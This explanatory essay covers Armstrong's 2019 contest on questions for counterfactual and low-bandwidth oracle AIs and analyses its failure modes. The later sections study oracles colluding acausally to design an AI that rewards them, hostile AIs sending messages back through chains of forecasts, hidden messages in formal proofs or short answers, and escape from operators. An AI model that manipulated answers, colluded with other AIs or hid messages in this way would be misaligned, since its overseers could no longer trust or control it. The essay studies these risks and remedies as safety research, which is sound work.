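so the oracle does best to name the team most likely to win. But with a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, the lottery would test the oracle's choice only once in 100 million questions, and a system that learns from its scores would learn almost nothing. The funder could instead ask for every team's chance of beating a random rival, and have the judge score only the figure for the team that the lottery makes team A. The oracle can't tell which figure will count, so it does best to make them all honest, and every erasure produces a score.

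The funder also has to intend to keep the promise. If the funder would back out of giving a year's money to two random teams, the oracle's answer describes a world without the lottery. Keeping the promise costs an average of two grants to randomly chosen teams for every hundred questions.

An entrant called sandfort turned the example into a general recipe for any question put to a low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a list of permitted answers. After an erasure, people try out one item from the list at random and calculate its reward. The oracle receives that reward if it named the same item, and minus infinity if it named another. This fails as written because every answer will probably miss the random item, which makes its expected reward minus infinity. Replacing minus infinity with any fixed, finite penalty solves the problem, because the penalty changes every answer's expected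 reward by the same amount and the best item still ranks first.

### Rules, dates and prizes

Armstrong set aside $350 for the best question to a counterfactual oracle, $350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 for other entries, mainly innovative ideas that didn't quite work. His post is dated 31 July 2019, although a newsletter of 8 July already linked to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Armstrong was a research associate, announced the contest in its *August 2019 Newsletter*. People could enter as often as they liked until the end of 31 August by posting comments that began with "Submission" and named one of the two designs.

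After seeing some of the entries, Armstrong added a clarification. Entrants had to specify the length of each episode and how to calculate the outcome by the time it ended. The oracle would run only once per episode, and anyone who wanted several oracles to work on the same problem had to justify it. In one of Armstrong's sample entries, the oracle predicts Google's share price in a month, and its loss after an erasure is the squared error. Armstrong assumes that the programmers won't ask any oracle the question again during that month.

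Many entries had no workable way of scoring the answer. One person wanted to ask "What is good?", and a reader replied that people would already need a definition of good to judge the answer. Others wanted the oracle to list the questions they should ask it. Armstrong (2019) wrote on 25 August, in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, that some entrants clearly hadn't understood the designs, and that every question needed an automated way of checking the answer. This requirement can only have been strict for the counterfactual oracle, because one of Armstrong's own sample questions for the low-bandwidth oracle asked which of his friends would surprise him most that fortnight, and he would decide the answer himself.

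Wei Dai replied to the reminder by suggesting that future contests reserve some of the prize money for comments. People who hadn't entered had no financial reason to point out flaws in the entries, and it seemed unfair that an important critique should earn nothing. Armstrong agreed.

Wei Dai also asked how capable an oracle entrants should assume, and whether they could assume that training had worked as intended. Armstrong declined to fix either assumption. He said that either a very effective idea with minimal assumptions or a fantastically effective one with stronger assumptions might win.

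### Work that people would have done

Wei Dai sent in eleven entries. In the first, he proposed asking a counterfactual oracle for the best future posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research:

1. The operators choose a period, such as the coming year, and ask for its ten best posts.
2. After an erasure, researchers write posts and vote on them as usual. At the end of the year, a machine-learning model measures how closely the oracle's texts resemble the ten top-rated posts, and the oracle's reward depends on the similarity.
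3. If there is no erasure, researchers read the predicted posts immediately and build on them.

The commitment requires no extra work here, because researchers would have written the posts anyway. After reading one batch, the operators can ask for the next year's posts, which would take the first batch into account. With a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, they would read an average of 99 batches before one was erased and they had to wait a year. This assumes the oracle can work out what researchers would discover, and any mistake in one batch could carry over into the next.

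Wei Dai thought the method was safe because people would see only the kind of posts they would have written themselves. Another commenter, Chris Leong, asked what would happen if a different AI would have written some of the posts to manipulate people. Wei Dai suggested predicting a private forum inside a research team instead. He also recognised that the oracle's text might exploit weaknesses in the similarity model, in which case people might need a simpler measure. Even a sound model could miss an important error, since a predicted proof with one wrong sign is almost identical to the correct one.

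He asked whether it counted against the entry that it resembled Christiano's counterfactual oversight. Armstrong encouraged him to submit other ideas anyway.

#### A committee that acts

In an entry called "Superintelligent Agents", Wei Dai used the oracle to predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next. Machinery then carries out the recommendation without waiting for the committee to meet. The committee can recommend further questions, which allows it to plan:

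1. The oracle predicts what would happen if the next action were X. After an erasure, people actually do X, and the committee describes or scores the consequences.
2. The operators repeat this for several possible actions.
3. The oracle predicts what the committee would recommend if it knew all those forecasts. After an erasure, the committee reads them and decides.

Wei Dai compared the result to a quantilizer, a system that chooses at random from the better actions people might take instead of searching for the single best one. The plan's first step has a serious drawback, because after an erasure people must carry out an action before anyone has seen a forecast of its consequences. If the committee considers 20 actions and each forecast has a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, there is an 18% chance that at least one forecast is erased and people have to act without one. The committee could therefore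 consider only actions it was willing to take without a forecast, although it needs forecasts most for the risky ones.

#### A message from next week

The commenter cousin_it proposed a simpler commitment. If the oracle stays silent, you wait a week and then write the message that would have been most useful to your past self. You ask the oracle to predict that message. Your future self chooses the content, which cousin_it suggested could be lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

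Wei Dai thought cousin_it's proposal was about as general as his own committee, since the committee could recommend showing the operator a message, and the message could recommend an action. The main difference is that a person reads cousin_it's message before anything happens.

Lottery numbers are the weakest of the examples. Tiny disturbances decide which balls come out, so the draw if you read the oracle's message may differ from the draw if you don't. An oracle that couldn't foresee the draw would also give a misleadingly precise answer. If its score depended on the squared distance from each number, and the balls ran from 1 to 49, its best forecast would be 25 for every ball. An earthquake warning would be far more reliable, because reading it doesn't affect the fault.

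In a second entry, sandfort added a delay that removes much of the difference between the read and unread worlds. The oracle chooses a message from a short list and a time to deliver it. After an erasure, no message arrives, and nobody learns about the erasure until the episode ends. People then enter the message they wish they had received and the time they wish it had arrived. If the oracle chose the same message, its penalty is the squared difference between its delivery time and the time they entered.

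A laboratory could use this as an alarm during a year-long research programme, to signal when further work would become worthless or dangerous. If its staff would look back and wish they had stopped in month seven, the alarm should sound in month seven. Until then, events are the same whether or not there has been an erasure, because nobody receives anything either way. Nor does a questioner's frustration at getting no answer distort the forecast. But the alarm works only if people can recognise the danger by the end of the year and can still report it to the oracle.

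### Amplification and the tree of questions

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, wanted to use the counterfactual oracle for iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's plan for making a system more capable than the people who train it. In this plan, a person answers hard questions by giving parts of them to an AI, and the AI learns to produce the same answers directly. The person can then use the improved AI to answer harder questions.

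In Hubinger's version, the oracle M answers a question Q. After an erasure, a person answers Q without seeing M's answer, but may ask M about anything other than Q. A program then measures the distance *d* between the two answers, and the oracle's loss is

L(Q) = d(H(Q | M), M(Q)),

where H(Q | M) is the person's answer with the oracle's help. For example, if Q is whether a city should build a tram line, the person might ask the oracle what it would cost and how many people would use it. Each of these sub-questions has its own chance of erasure and follows the same procedure. Hubinger said that the scheme didn't actually work, because nothing guaranteed that training would produce an oracle that pursued this objective. He did think the objective itself had a good chance of being the right one.

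Wei Dai asked whether it was safe to consult the oracle during an erasure. The person reads the answers to the sub-questions, so the oracle could use those answers to make the main answer easier to predict. For example, it might give such vague figures for the tram that the person would be sure to write "more study needed".

Christiano replied that each oracle optimizes only for its score on its own question, so the oracle estimating the tram's cost gains nothing by making the main question easier for another oracle. If oracles did optimize for one another's scores, he added, problems would arise even without sub-questions, since an oracle could use today's answer to get an easier question tomorrow.

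Wei Dai still saw a difference, because a manipulative answer today might change which question comes up tomorrow, while a manipulative answer to a sub-question makes the main question easier. Christiano objected that today's answer can change both tomorrow's question and its correct answer. Wei Dai had assumed that each question would include the full history, so earlier manipulation couldn't make that question easier. He then realised that an oracle that escaped could supply a false history. Christiano thought this line of argument was doomed and preferred to ask which systems training would select.

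Hubinger proposed a stricter rule, under which the oracle would be rewarded only if every sub-question was erased too. The person would then never see any of the oracle's answers during a scored episode. Wei Dai pointed out that people would have to work through the whole tree of questions by hand. If each question splits into three for ten levels, the tree contains 88,573 questions. At an hour each, they would take one person about 44 working years, and every further level would roughly triple the time. The oracle is supposed to predict what people would answer, but without the oracle's answers they would run out of resources before they had one.

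Scores would also be rare. If each erasure had a 1 in 100 chance, a question with three sub-questions would produce a score once in 100 million attempts. Hubinger suggested making erasures more likely further down the tree, or increasing the reward with depth. Neither change reduces the work people have to do after a complete erasure. Wei Dai thought it would make more sense to predict what people would write after thinking normally for a while, as in his forum entry, and didn't see what amplification added. Hubinger conceded the point.

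He then tried making the oracles compete. Each oracle's loss would be its own error minus the average error on the other erased questions in the tree. For errors of 3, 2 and 1, the adjusted losses are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. If manipulation makes the person more predictable and reduces every error by 1, the adjusted losses stay the same, so the oracles gain nothing from cooperating. But Hubinger noticed that the subtracted average doesn't depend on the answer being scored. The usual training method adjusts a system according to how its answer affects the loss, so it would produce the same system with or without this term.

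Another commenter found a problem with the distance measure. The oracle could answer every question with an argument that convinces the reader to give that same argument as their own answer. A person who read it in reply to a sub-question would copy it out, and the oracle's answer to the main question would match theirs perfectly, so a self-confirming prediction would pass from one level of the tree to the next.

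Christiano's condition offers some protection. At the bottom of the tree, the person answers without consulting anyone, so an oracle that cares only about its own question does best there by predicting an ordinary answer. The levels above then receive ordinary answers too. If the person can always ask a further sub-question, there is no bottom level, and the argument can be self-sustaining.

### Forecasts of events

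One entrant wanted to give the counterfactual oracle every question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, due to be settled before a certain date. The oracle would return a prediction for each, and its score after an erasure would be the points it would have earned on the site. This met Armstrong's requirements with almost nothing added, because Metaculus already wrote the questions, determined the answers and calculated the points.

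A former forecaster in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme, proposed something similar and described a difficulty with precise questions. Forecasters had once given a low probability to a peace treaty because they didn't expect a lasting peace. The two countries signed a treaty that broke down two days later, so the forecasters were wrong. An oracle that predicted the short-lived treaty would have scored better, but its answer would have been little use to someone who wanted to know whether there would be peace.

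Wei Dai's "Pre-crime" entry has the counterfactual oracle predict future crimes. After an erasure, a machine would compare the predictions with a database of the crimes that occurred. The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its forecast, which is useful here because the police want to know what will happen if they don't intervene. Its score doesn't fall when they use a forecast to prevent a crime, because it is scored only after erasures. An oracle scored on published forecasts would be marked wrong whenever the police prevented a crime it had predicted.

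Wei Dai warned that the oracle couldn't predict a crime that disabled the oracle itself or the system that scores it, since no score would follow. A commenter suggested giving the oracle a provisional score immediately, as if such an attack were going to happen, and correcting the score later if there was no attack. If the oracle puts the chance of an attack at 20% and is scored by negative squared error, it first receives −0.64, the score for an attack. If no attack happens, it then receives another 0.60, which brings its total to −0.04, the correct score for no attack.

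Wei Dai thought this might work for an oracle programmed to care about its reward. But a trained oracle would learn only in cases where it survived, so it would still learn not to predict successful attacks. He then realised that failed attacks would leave evidence, and that people could treat a forecast of one as a warning.

His "Debate prep" entry uses repeated forecasts. The oracle predicts a future debate, the candidate prepares using the transcript, and the oracle predicts the debate again. Each forecast shows how the debate would go given the preparation done so far. The candidate stops when the forecasts consistently show a win, or when an erasure occurs. Repeating the question this way is allowed because the ban on repeated questions applies only after an erasure.

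### Searches that people can check

The two prize-winning ideas for the low-bandwidth oracle used it to direct people's attention. In William_S's entry, people list possible lines of criticism of a plan for building a safe AI. The oracle picks one, and another is chosen at random. People spend a fixed period thinking about both, and the oracle gets a reward if they judge its choice more useful. Finding a fatal problem that everyone had missed would count as very useful.

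This applies Armstrong's team comparison to ideas and has the same weakness, that people may reward whatever impresses them. An entrant with a similar proposal admitted that it would favour apparent over actual insight. Armstrong answered that this would remain a problem until people could measure actual insight.

Wei Dai's "Bug Finder" has a firmer test. The oracle names a place in a program and a type of bug, such as a buffer overflow. Experts search there for that type of bug, and the reward depends on how serious a bug they find. The bugs exist before the oracle answers, so naming one doesn't create it.

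In "Pre-Crime 2", the oracle names a location on Earth and a place to search there, such as a basement or a browser history, for evidence of the most serious crime that people are planning or committing. Investigators start with a limited search and search the suspects more intrusively only if they find enough evidence. The oracle's reward depends on the seriousness of the crime. Wei Dai described this as a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to prevent threats to humanity's survival.

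Some of these lists are far from short. The amount of information in an answer depends on the size of the list, which can be estimated with a few assumptions:

| Entry | Possible list | Information in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plan criticism | 32 lines of thought | 5 bits |
| Bug Finder | 1 million lines of code, 4 types of bug | 22 bits |
| Pre-Crime 2 | All land in 10-metre squares, 10 places to search in each | 44 bits |
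| Wei Dai's "Evacuation!" | Any combination of 100 neighbourhoods to evacuate | 100 bits |

A search location is an awkward way to send a message that could free the oracle, but 44 bits can encode about nine letters. Operators could shorten some of the lists. One commenter noted that existing fault-locating software could narrow down where a bug might be. With 1,000 suspect places and four types of bug, the oracle's answer would carry only 12 bits.

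An entry that didn't win a prize works without a short list. The oracle ranks a million possible experiments by how much practical knowledge they would produce. A program picks three at random, and scientists perform them without knowing how the oracle ranked them. Experts then rank the three results, and the oracle gets a positive score only if its ranking agrees with theirs. The program then reveals the oracle's ten highest-ranked experiments.

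A choice of ten from a million carries nearly 180 bits, so this is hardly a low-bandwidth oracle. But as long as the program keeps the rest of the ranking secret, nobody receives information from the oracle until the experts have finished, so the oracle can't gain by influencing the experts. Operators get a score from every episode and lose no answers to erasure, though they must wait for the three experiments before reading anything.

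One entrant proposed asking the counterfactual oracle for proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The checker can score each proof immediately, and the episode can end before anyone reads it, so random erasure is unnecessary. The proof may still be unsafe to read. When another entrant assumed that a valid formal proof couldn't contain a hidden message, Armstrong replied that he could easily hide one by adding unnecessary lemmas and steps.

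### The results

Armstrong announced the winners on 17 June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, with an apology for taking so long.

| Prize | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $350, counterfactual oracle | Wei Dai, for any one of several entries | The most useful ways of learning what people would have achieved if they had done the work |
| $350, low-bandwidth oracle | Wei Dai and William_S, jointly | Predicting crime, and criticising plans |
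| $150 | cousin_it | Finding a flaw in chains of oracles whose forecasts overlap in time |
| $50 | Hubinger | Using oracles for amplification |
| $50 | Christiano | A critique of Hubinger's entry that helped Armstrong understand Christiano's approach and his own |
| $25 | Gurkenglas | Using oracles to see how predictable history was |
| $25 | romeostevensit | A thorough outline of issues to consider |

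Armstrong also praised Wei Dai's idea for using an oracle repeatedly, which was probably "Debate prep". He found the history entry fascinating but had no idea how to make it work precisely. The oracle would be asked how well an idealised predictor, which considers every possible computer program and favours the shorter ones, would have predicted the historical record step by step. A graph of the predictor's score might show when it had worked out the laws of the universe. No computer can run this predictor exactly, so an automated judge would have no correct graph to compare with the oracle's.

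Armstrong gave the top prize for ideas that automate or speed up human work. That could be very valuable, as the 99 batches of forum posts suggest, but it limits what the oracle can contribute. If researchers would have spent the year repeating a mistake, an oracle that detected the mistake would get a higher reward for reproducing it than for correcting it. The same is true of the committee. But with cousin_it's message, the writer has seen a week of events that the reader hasn't, so the oracle can supply new facts as well as save time.

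In the entries that go furthest beyond imitation, an event or a test determines the score. Experts who could never have searched a million lines of code can still confirm a bug once the oracle has pointed to it. The forecasting-site entry and the ranking of experiments also reward the oracle for providing information that people don't have. Plan criticism falls in between, because the oracle can find a flaw that everyone has missed but earns the reward only if the people who look into it recognise the flaw.

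Hubinger's scheme could also do more than an unaided person can, but only if the person reads the oracle's answers to sub-questions after an erasure. If the answers to all the sub-questions are erased too, the oracle again predicts only what people could work out by themselves.

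## When several oracles interact, or one predicts a hostile future

cousin_it's contest entry, in which an oracle predicts the message you would send yourself from a week ahead, assumes that you will still be in charge when the week is over. If a hostile AI takes control before then, it can write the message instead, and an accurate oracle will pass on what it wrote. cousin_it pointed this out in the entry itself, and Armstrong gave $150 for the discovery.

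The oracle in this story works as intended, but the answer it gives is a message from a hostile AI. Wei Dai realised that the same flaw affected his committee, Christiano's counterfactual oversight and perhaps every other system that imitates people.

### How a message travels back

Suppose that, without help from any oracle, a hostile AI would start running on the evening of 10 June. Every day at noon, somebody asks an oracle to predict the message people will write two days later. If people read a message from the hostile AI at noon, it persuades them to have the AI running by that evening.

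| Oracle asked at noon on | Message due at noon on | AI starts after an erasure | AI starts if people read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 11 June | 10 June | 9 June |
| 8 June | 10 June | 9 June | 8 June |
| 7 June | 9 June | 8 June | 7 June |

The oracle asked on 9 June predicts a message from the AI that starts on 10 June. That AI starts too late to write the message that the oracle asked on 8 June has to predict. But if the 8 June answer is erased, people will probably still read the 9 June answer, and the AI will start on 9 June. The oracle asked on 8 June therefore also predicts a message from the AI, and so does the one before it.

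None of these oracles predicts more than two days ahead, but a year of daily questions could make the AI arrive about a year earlier. cousin_it thought oracles could pass such messages back from decades in the future. Occasional erasures don't stop the messages, because with a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, each oracle still predicts that people will read the next answer.

In Armstrong's version for numerical forecasts, the hostile AI controls the quantity that the oracle is forecasting. It makes the forecast come true only if the last few digits contain a message that would lead people to build the AI sooner. This violates one of the conditions behind the reward rule, that after an erasure the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast. No human sees the erased forecast, but the AI can read it and adjust the outcome to match.

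The message has to get the AI running before the oracle's prediction period ends, because nothing later affects the oracle's reward. Armstrong also argued that the chain can only hasten the arrival of a hostile AI that would have existed anyway.

### Whether the hostile AI would bother

Wei Dai pointed out that the hostile AI would have to make a sacrifice, because it gains nothing in its own world from whatever it puts into the message. It exists in a world where nobody read the oracle's answer, while the people it wants to persuade are in the world where somebody did.

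He compared this to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which Armstrong also discusses in *ACDT*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying gains you nothing, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average.

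Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it brings about, recommends keeping the $100. Updateless decision theory, which follows the policy that looked best before the toss, recommends paying. A hostile AI that reasons this way has better odds than the person in the puzzle. With a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, people read the oracle's answer in 99 cases for every one in which the AI has to write a message. The policy is worthwhile unless the AI's loss from writing the message is more than 99 times its gain from an answer being read, and writing a message takes very little effort.

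The oracle needs no unusual decision theory for any of this. cousin_it accepted Wei Dai's point and agreed with him that it was too sweeping to say nobody should use such oracles.

A low-bandwidth oracle can have a milder form of the problem that doesn't depend on the puzzle. Suppose its list contains several policies, one of which would stop a hostile AI that is about to appear. The oracle does better by recommending a policy under which the AI wins and gives the oracle the maximum reward. People act on the recommendation in the same world where the AI rewards the oracle, so neither the AI nor the oracle has to sacrifice anything for another world.

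### Breaking the chain

cousin_it first suggested using only short-range oracles, and never using one during another's prediction period. This would need worldwide coordination. It would also protect people today only if everyone kept to the rule in the future, when they would be tempted to use longer periods.

In the discussion under *Contest*, cousin_it and another commenter proposed a better fix. Whenever an oracle that predicts N days ahead has an erasure, nobody uses any oracle for the next N days. Clients buy insurance against the interruption and can otherwise ask as many questions as they like.

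In the example, an erasure on 7 June would now stop all questions until noon on 9 June. The AI could not start before the message was due, so the oracle would predict an ordinary human message. The oracle asked on 9 June would still be compromised, because the hostile AI starts during its prediction period without help. The repair therefore limits the AI to a single jump, which is at most two days here but could be a year for an oracle that predicts a year ahead.

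The pause is a minor inconvenience for short-range predictions but a serious one for long-range predictions. If people ask one question a day about the coming year, with a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, oracles will be out of use about 78% of the time. At 1,000 questions a day, the first erasure will come after about two and a half hours on average, and people will then have to go a year without oracles. The oracle must also expect people to respect the pause. If it expects them to cheat, it will predict the world in which they do.

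Armstrong considered several other ways to reduce the risk:

- **Assume wider erasure.** Each oracle could answer as if every other oracle's answer during its prediction period had been erased too. Its designers would need a definition that covers all those oracles.
- **Keep one date clear.** If no prediction period includes a certain date, the chain can't cross it.
- **Predict only minutes ahead.** A hostile AI would have to take over and reward the oracle in an absurdly short time.
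- **Guard the oracle.** A shutdown system could cancel the oracle's entire reward if a takeover seemed imminent.

He proposed combining the guard with a steep discount on later rewards. For example, suppose an oracle makes a forecast for each of the next 12 months, each month's reward counts half as much as the previous month's, and honest forecasts earn 80% of the maximum. If a hostile AI takes over after six months and gives the oracle the maximum reward from then on, the total rises only from 1.600 to 1.606, where 1 is the maximum reward for the first month. A shutdown would leave the oracle with no reward, so a 0.4% risk of one is enough to cancel the gain.

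The discount doesn't help with cousin_it's message, because all the reward for that message comes at the end. The guard might help, because if it cancels the reward in every world where a takeover happens, the oracle has to choose its answer for the worlds without one. But the guard has to detect the takeover and act before the AI disables it.

#### Limiting a single jump

Operators can also accept that a hostile AI may have written some of the predicted messages, and ask questions whose answers that AI can barely change. One commenter imagined a 1% chance that such an AI would appear within a month. If the operators read one full message, sampled according to the predicted probabilities, they would run a 1% risk of disaster.

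Instead, they could ask only whether there is more than a 20% chance that the message will say "yes", meaning that a certain line of research has paid off. The AI controls 1% of the probability. If the oracle answers that the chance is above 20%, then the chance in a world without the AI is above 19.1%. If it answers that the chance is 20% or less, the chance without the AI is at most 20.2%. The AI can change the answer only when the chance without it is very close to 20%.

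The commenter estimated that one such answer could at most double the chance of a hostile AI before the next question. But the risk could still become large over a series of questions, since six doublings would take it from 1% to 64%.

A related contest entry proposed borrowing methods from differential privacy, the study of how to publish results that depend very little on any individual record. The median illustrates how this could work for numbers. If the operators sample 100 forecasts and a hostile AI wrote ten of them, the median still lies between about the 44th and 56th percentiles of the other 90. Scientific papers have no median, though, and the entrant found that the proposed method would completely scramble messages that people simply wanted to read.

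### Oracles with separate erasures

Counterfactual oracles can also interfere with one another when no hostile AI is involved. One commenter imagined several groups that each build an oracle to predict the stock market and use separate random draws to decide when to erase its answers. When one group's answer is erased, people still read the other groups' answers. Each oracle therefore learns from a world that the other oracles have influenced.

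Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own prediction, but it accounts for people seeing DeepMind's. DeepMind's oracle does the same in reverse. If either prediction is not a fixed point, the other oracle has an incentive to predict something different, so the two settle only at a fixed point.

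The fictional company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two oracles forecast its profit, each with its own 1 in 100 chance of erasure, and people react to the average of the forecasts they see. After an erasure, there is a 99% chance that the other oracle's forecast, *p*, is published. The expected profit is then

0.99 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6*p*) + 0.01 × 6 = 4.218 + 0.594*p*.

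If both oracles begin by forecasting 6, their forecasts rise to 7.8, then 8.8, and end up at about 10.4. A single oracle without erasure would forecast 10.5, so the two oracles lose nearly all the benefit of erasure, even though neither has an incentive to influence anyone.

Designers might try to avoid this by having each oracle predict a world where it doesn't exist, but the other oracles would still exist in that world. With two oracles, each predicts a world containing one oracle that forecasts 6, so its own forecast is 7.8, and every further oracle brings the forecasts closer to 10.5. Even a single oracle isn't safe, according to Rubi and Johannes, because people in a world without it would want their question answered and might build another.

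They conclude that the oracle should predict a world where oracles do not and cannot exist, and say that nobody knows how to train for this. One reader suggested a world where oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions, so people would have no reason to build another. That world is closer to the real one, but the training problem remains.

If all the groups shared one random draw, they could create such a world for short periods. Both company oracles would then be erased together and would learn to forecast 6. For a forecast of next year's profit, the groups would have to withhold every relevant answer for the whole year, because a forecast published in March can still change the profit. This is much like cousin_it's pause and has the same drawback. A careful laboratory can't do it alone, because its training data depends on what its competitors publish.

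In an extreme example from the same discussions, one oracle predicts stock prices and another predicts crop yields. Each simulates the world as it would be without its own answer. Suppose both produce figures that contain the code of the same hostile AI. If either oracle is silent, people read the other's figures and build the AI, which then manipulates prices and harvests to reproduce its code. Both predictions are correct, though neither oracle has planned anything. The example shows only that such a pair of predictions would be consistent, not how two oracles would arrive at it.

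### Cooperation without communication

An oracle that does plan could cooperate with others on purpose. In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, a commenter considered a set of answers, K, that would make the release of all future oracles more likely. One oracle might escape, for example, take power and free the rest. Let K\* be the event that some earlier oracle has already given such an answer, and O(K) the event that the current oracle gives one. The commenter saw a possible danger if

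P(K\* | O(K)) > P(K\*).

The current oracle can't change what earlier oracles did, but if they reasoned the same way, its own choice is evidence about theirs. If it gives an answer from K, others have probably done so too, and one of them may free it in the moments before its operators shut it down.

The reward rule makes this incentive strong. Suppose an honest forecast would earn 0.8 after an erasure and release is worth 1. If the chance of erasure is 1 in 100, the honest forecast has an expected reward of only 0.008. The oracle will then give the dangerous answer if doing so raises the estimated chance of release by more than 0.8 percentage points. If the chance of erasure is 1 in 1,000, an increase of more than 0.08 points is enough. Armstrong's advice to make erasures rarer therefore strengthens the incentive to give the dangerous answer.

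LessWrong's article on *acausal trade* describes how two agents can each benefit by working out what the other wants and doing it, even if they cannot communicate or affect each other. The idea comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player who is certain that the other reasons identically may cooperate, expecting the other to make the same choice, which is known as superrationality.

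Armstrong showed how two counterfactual oracles could use such reasoning to create a hostile AI that would not otherwise exist. Each oracle hides in its answer the design of an AI that will reward the other oracle if the other did the same. When people read the first oracle's answer, that oracle gets no reward whatever it wrote, so helping the second doesn't affect its own reward. If the second oracle's answer has been erased, the AI can ensure that the second gets the maximum reward.

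The exchange can be put into numbers. Suppose each oracle has an independent 1 in 100 chance of erasure, and an honest forecast earns 0.8 in an ordinary world. If people build the AI, it gives an erased oracle 1 for a manipulative answer and 0 for an honest one. In every other case, a manipulative answer earns 0. The first oracle's expected reward is then:

| First oracle's answer | Second oracle is honest | Second oracle is manipulative |
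|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.008 | 0.00008 |
| Manipulative | 0 | 0.0099 |

Both oracles do better if both manipulate than if both are honest. The oracles design this AI to keep their bargain, so unlike the AI in cousin_it's chain, it doesn't need any particular view of counterfactual mugging.

Low-bandwidth oracles can cooperate too, by each supplying part of a longer message, as in the case of the two 5-bit answers.

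One commenter noted that building only one oracle wouldn't solve the problem, because the oracle might not be sure it is the only one. It could design an AI that searches for other oracles and rewards those that would have done the same. Another commenter worried that this could happen early, since an oracle that knows little about the world can't rule out others. The reply was that the AI still has to appear before the oracle's episode ends and find an oracle whose answer was erased, which makes success unlikely at first.

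Similar reasoning could lead a single oracle to coordinate its answers across episodes. Rubi and Johannes point out that even if an oracle cares only about its current reward, it may treat its choice as evidence about what it does in other episodes. It might then give a less accurate answer now, expecting that it chooses its past and future answers to help this one.

### A rule for refusing every deal

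One possible remedy is to build oracles that use causal decision theory, so that they ignore what their choices reveal about other oracles. Armstrong accepted that two such oracles would not trade with each other, but he thought this insufficient because other people may build oracles that reason differently.

Suppose the second oracle uses functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a procedure and takes into account everyone who runs or predicts that procedure. It commits to giving the manipulative answer. The first oracle, which uses causal decision theory, can read the second's code and knows the second will give that answer. The first can earn 0.0099 by manipulating or 0.00008 by being honest, so it manipulates.

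The table also casts doubt on Armstrong's assumption about two causal oracles. Each oracle does best by matching the behavior it expects from the other, whether that is honesty or manipulation. Causal reasoning alone doesn't determine which behavior they expect at the start, and the stock and crop oracles are an example where both expect manipulation.

Armstrong's remedy is a rule he called anti-functional decision theory, which works in two stages:

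1. The oracle works out what the world would be like, including what other oracles would do, if its own procedure always produced a fixed default answer, such as a blank page.
2. It holds that world constant and chooses the answer that earns the most in it.

If the first oracle always produced a blank page, the second would gain nothing from manipulation and would be honest. The first oracle then assumes the second is honest and finds that its own best answer is honest too. The blank-page default gives the oracles an honest starting point, which removes the ambiguity that two causal oracles face.

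Armstrong lists combinations that seem safe, including any group of counterfactual oracles in which all but one use the new rule. He also considered low-bandwidth oracles safe under the rule if they answer simultaneously and in isolation. If they answer in turn, none of the decision theories he lists helps, because an earlier oracle's answer can directly influence a later one.

#### Whether the remedy works

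The rule prevents the simplest deal, but a second oracle can try to evade it. If the second oracle would manipulate even in response to a blank page, the first stage of the calculation includes that manipulation, and the first oracle manipulates in return. The second oracle therefore has a reason to pretend that its answer is fixed.

Armstrong replied that the first oracle must recognise the pretence, since nobody would really want to manipulate in exchange for a blank page. It must also check whether some earlier agent built the second oracle to be stubborn and, if so, apply the rule to that agent's decision. The remedy relies on the oracle recognising every such strategy, but the oracle doesn't have to distinguish threats from fair offers, because it refuses both.

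The rule also makes forecasts less accurate. Suppose the two oracles that forecast the company's profit adopt it, and neither treats the other as a copy of itself. Each assumes that the other is responding to a blank page and will forecast 6, so its own forecast is about 7.8. But the other oracle also publishes 7.8, so the average profit after an erasure is about 8.8. The rule stops the climb towards 10.4, but it leaves an error of about 1 in the cases that the automated judge scores. Armstrong acknowledged that such an oracle behaves as if it had an incorrect view of reality.

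He recommended the rule only for oracles. An agent that follows it betrays even an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, and would do better by replacing itself with an agent that follows a different rule, so designers would have to make sure the rule stayed in place.

Finally, the oracle has to know which oracle it is. If it might be any of several copies, even a causal reasoner will choose the policy that is best for all of them, and the copies will cooperate again. Armstrong thought designers could tell it to behave as the oracle in a particular box, answering a particular question at a particular time.

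A commenter asked what that instruction would mean to a trained model, whose input could equally come from a distant superintelligence simulating the box. Armstrong suggested telling the oracle to assign such simulations zero probability. The commenter replied that a simulation could include the same instruction and still reward whatever answer the superintelligence wanted, so the designers would have to build the assumption into the oracle before anyone asked it a question.

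## Whether training would produce the motive the design assumes

An instruction about which simulations to ignore, or which episode to care about, works only if designers can choose what an oracle cares about. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that designers can. They model the oracle as a reward-maximising agent and prove which answer gets such an agent the most reward. But engineers adjust a neural network's parameters until it does well in training, rather than giving it a goal directly, and it may do well for reasons they never intended.

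Michaël Trazzi, who objected to the zero rewards, also raised this problem in 2019. He thought the design assumed the problem was already solved, because it took for granted a "god oracle" that maximises the right quantity from its first day and explained only how people could consult it without letting its answers influence them.

### Dangerous answers by accident

Trazzi worried that an untrained oracle might produce a dangerous message by chance, which would require no motive. Shutting the oracle down wouldn't help, because people would still read the message. One commenter added that the message might contain the source code of a successor, or of an assistant with a narrow job such as securing the oracle's release.

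Ryan Carey, a researcher who studies the incentives of AI systems, replied that random guesses would practically never do this, and another commenter agreed. They are probably right about long messages. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters, so even if a billion of them would free the oracle, random typing would produce one about once in 2 × 10¹⁹ answers.

Even an untrained oracle can do harm with a short answer. An untrained network often starts with forecasts close to zero, and in Armstrong's example a forecast of zero leads a company owner to close a healthy business. A system that has already learned to write from human text doesn't guess at random, and some of its early answers may be persuasive. Operators can avoid both risks by erasing every answer until the oracle is competent. After that, the danger depends on the goal it has learned.

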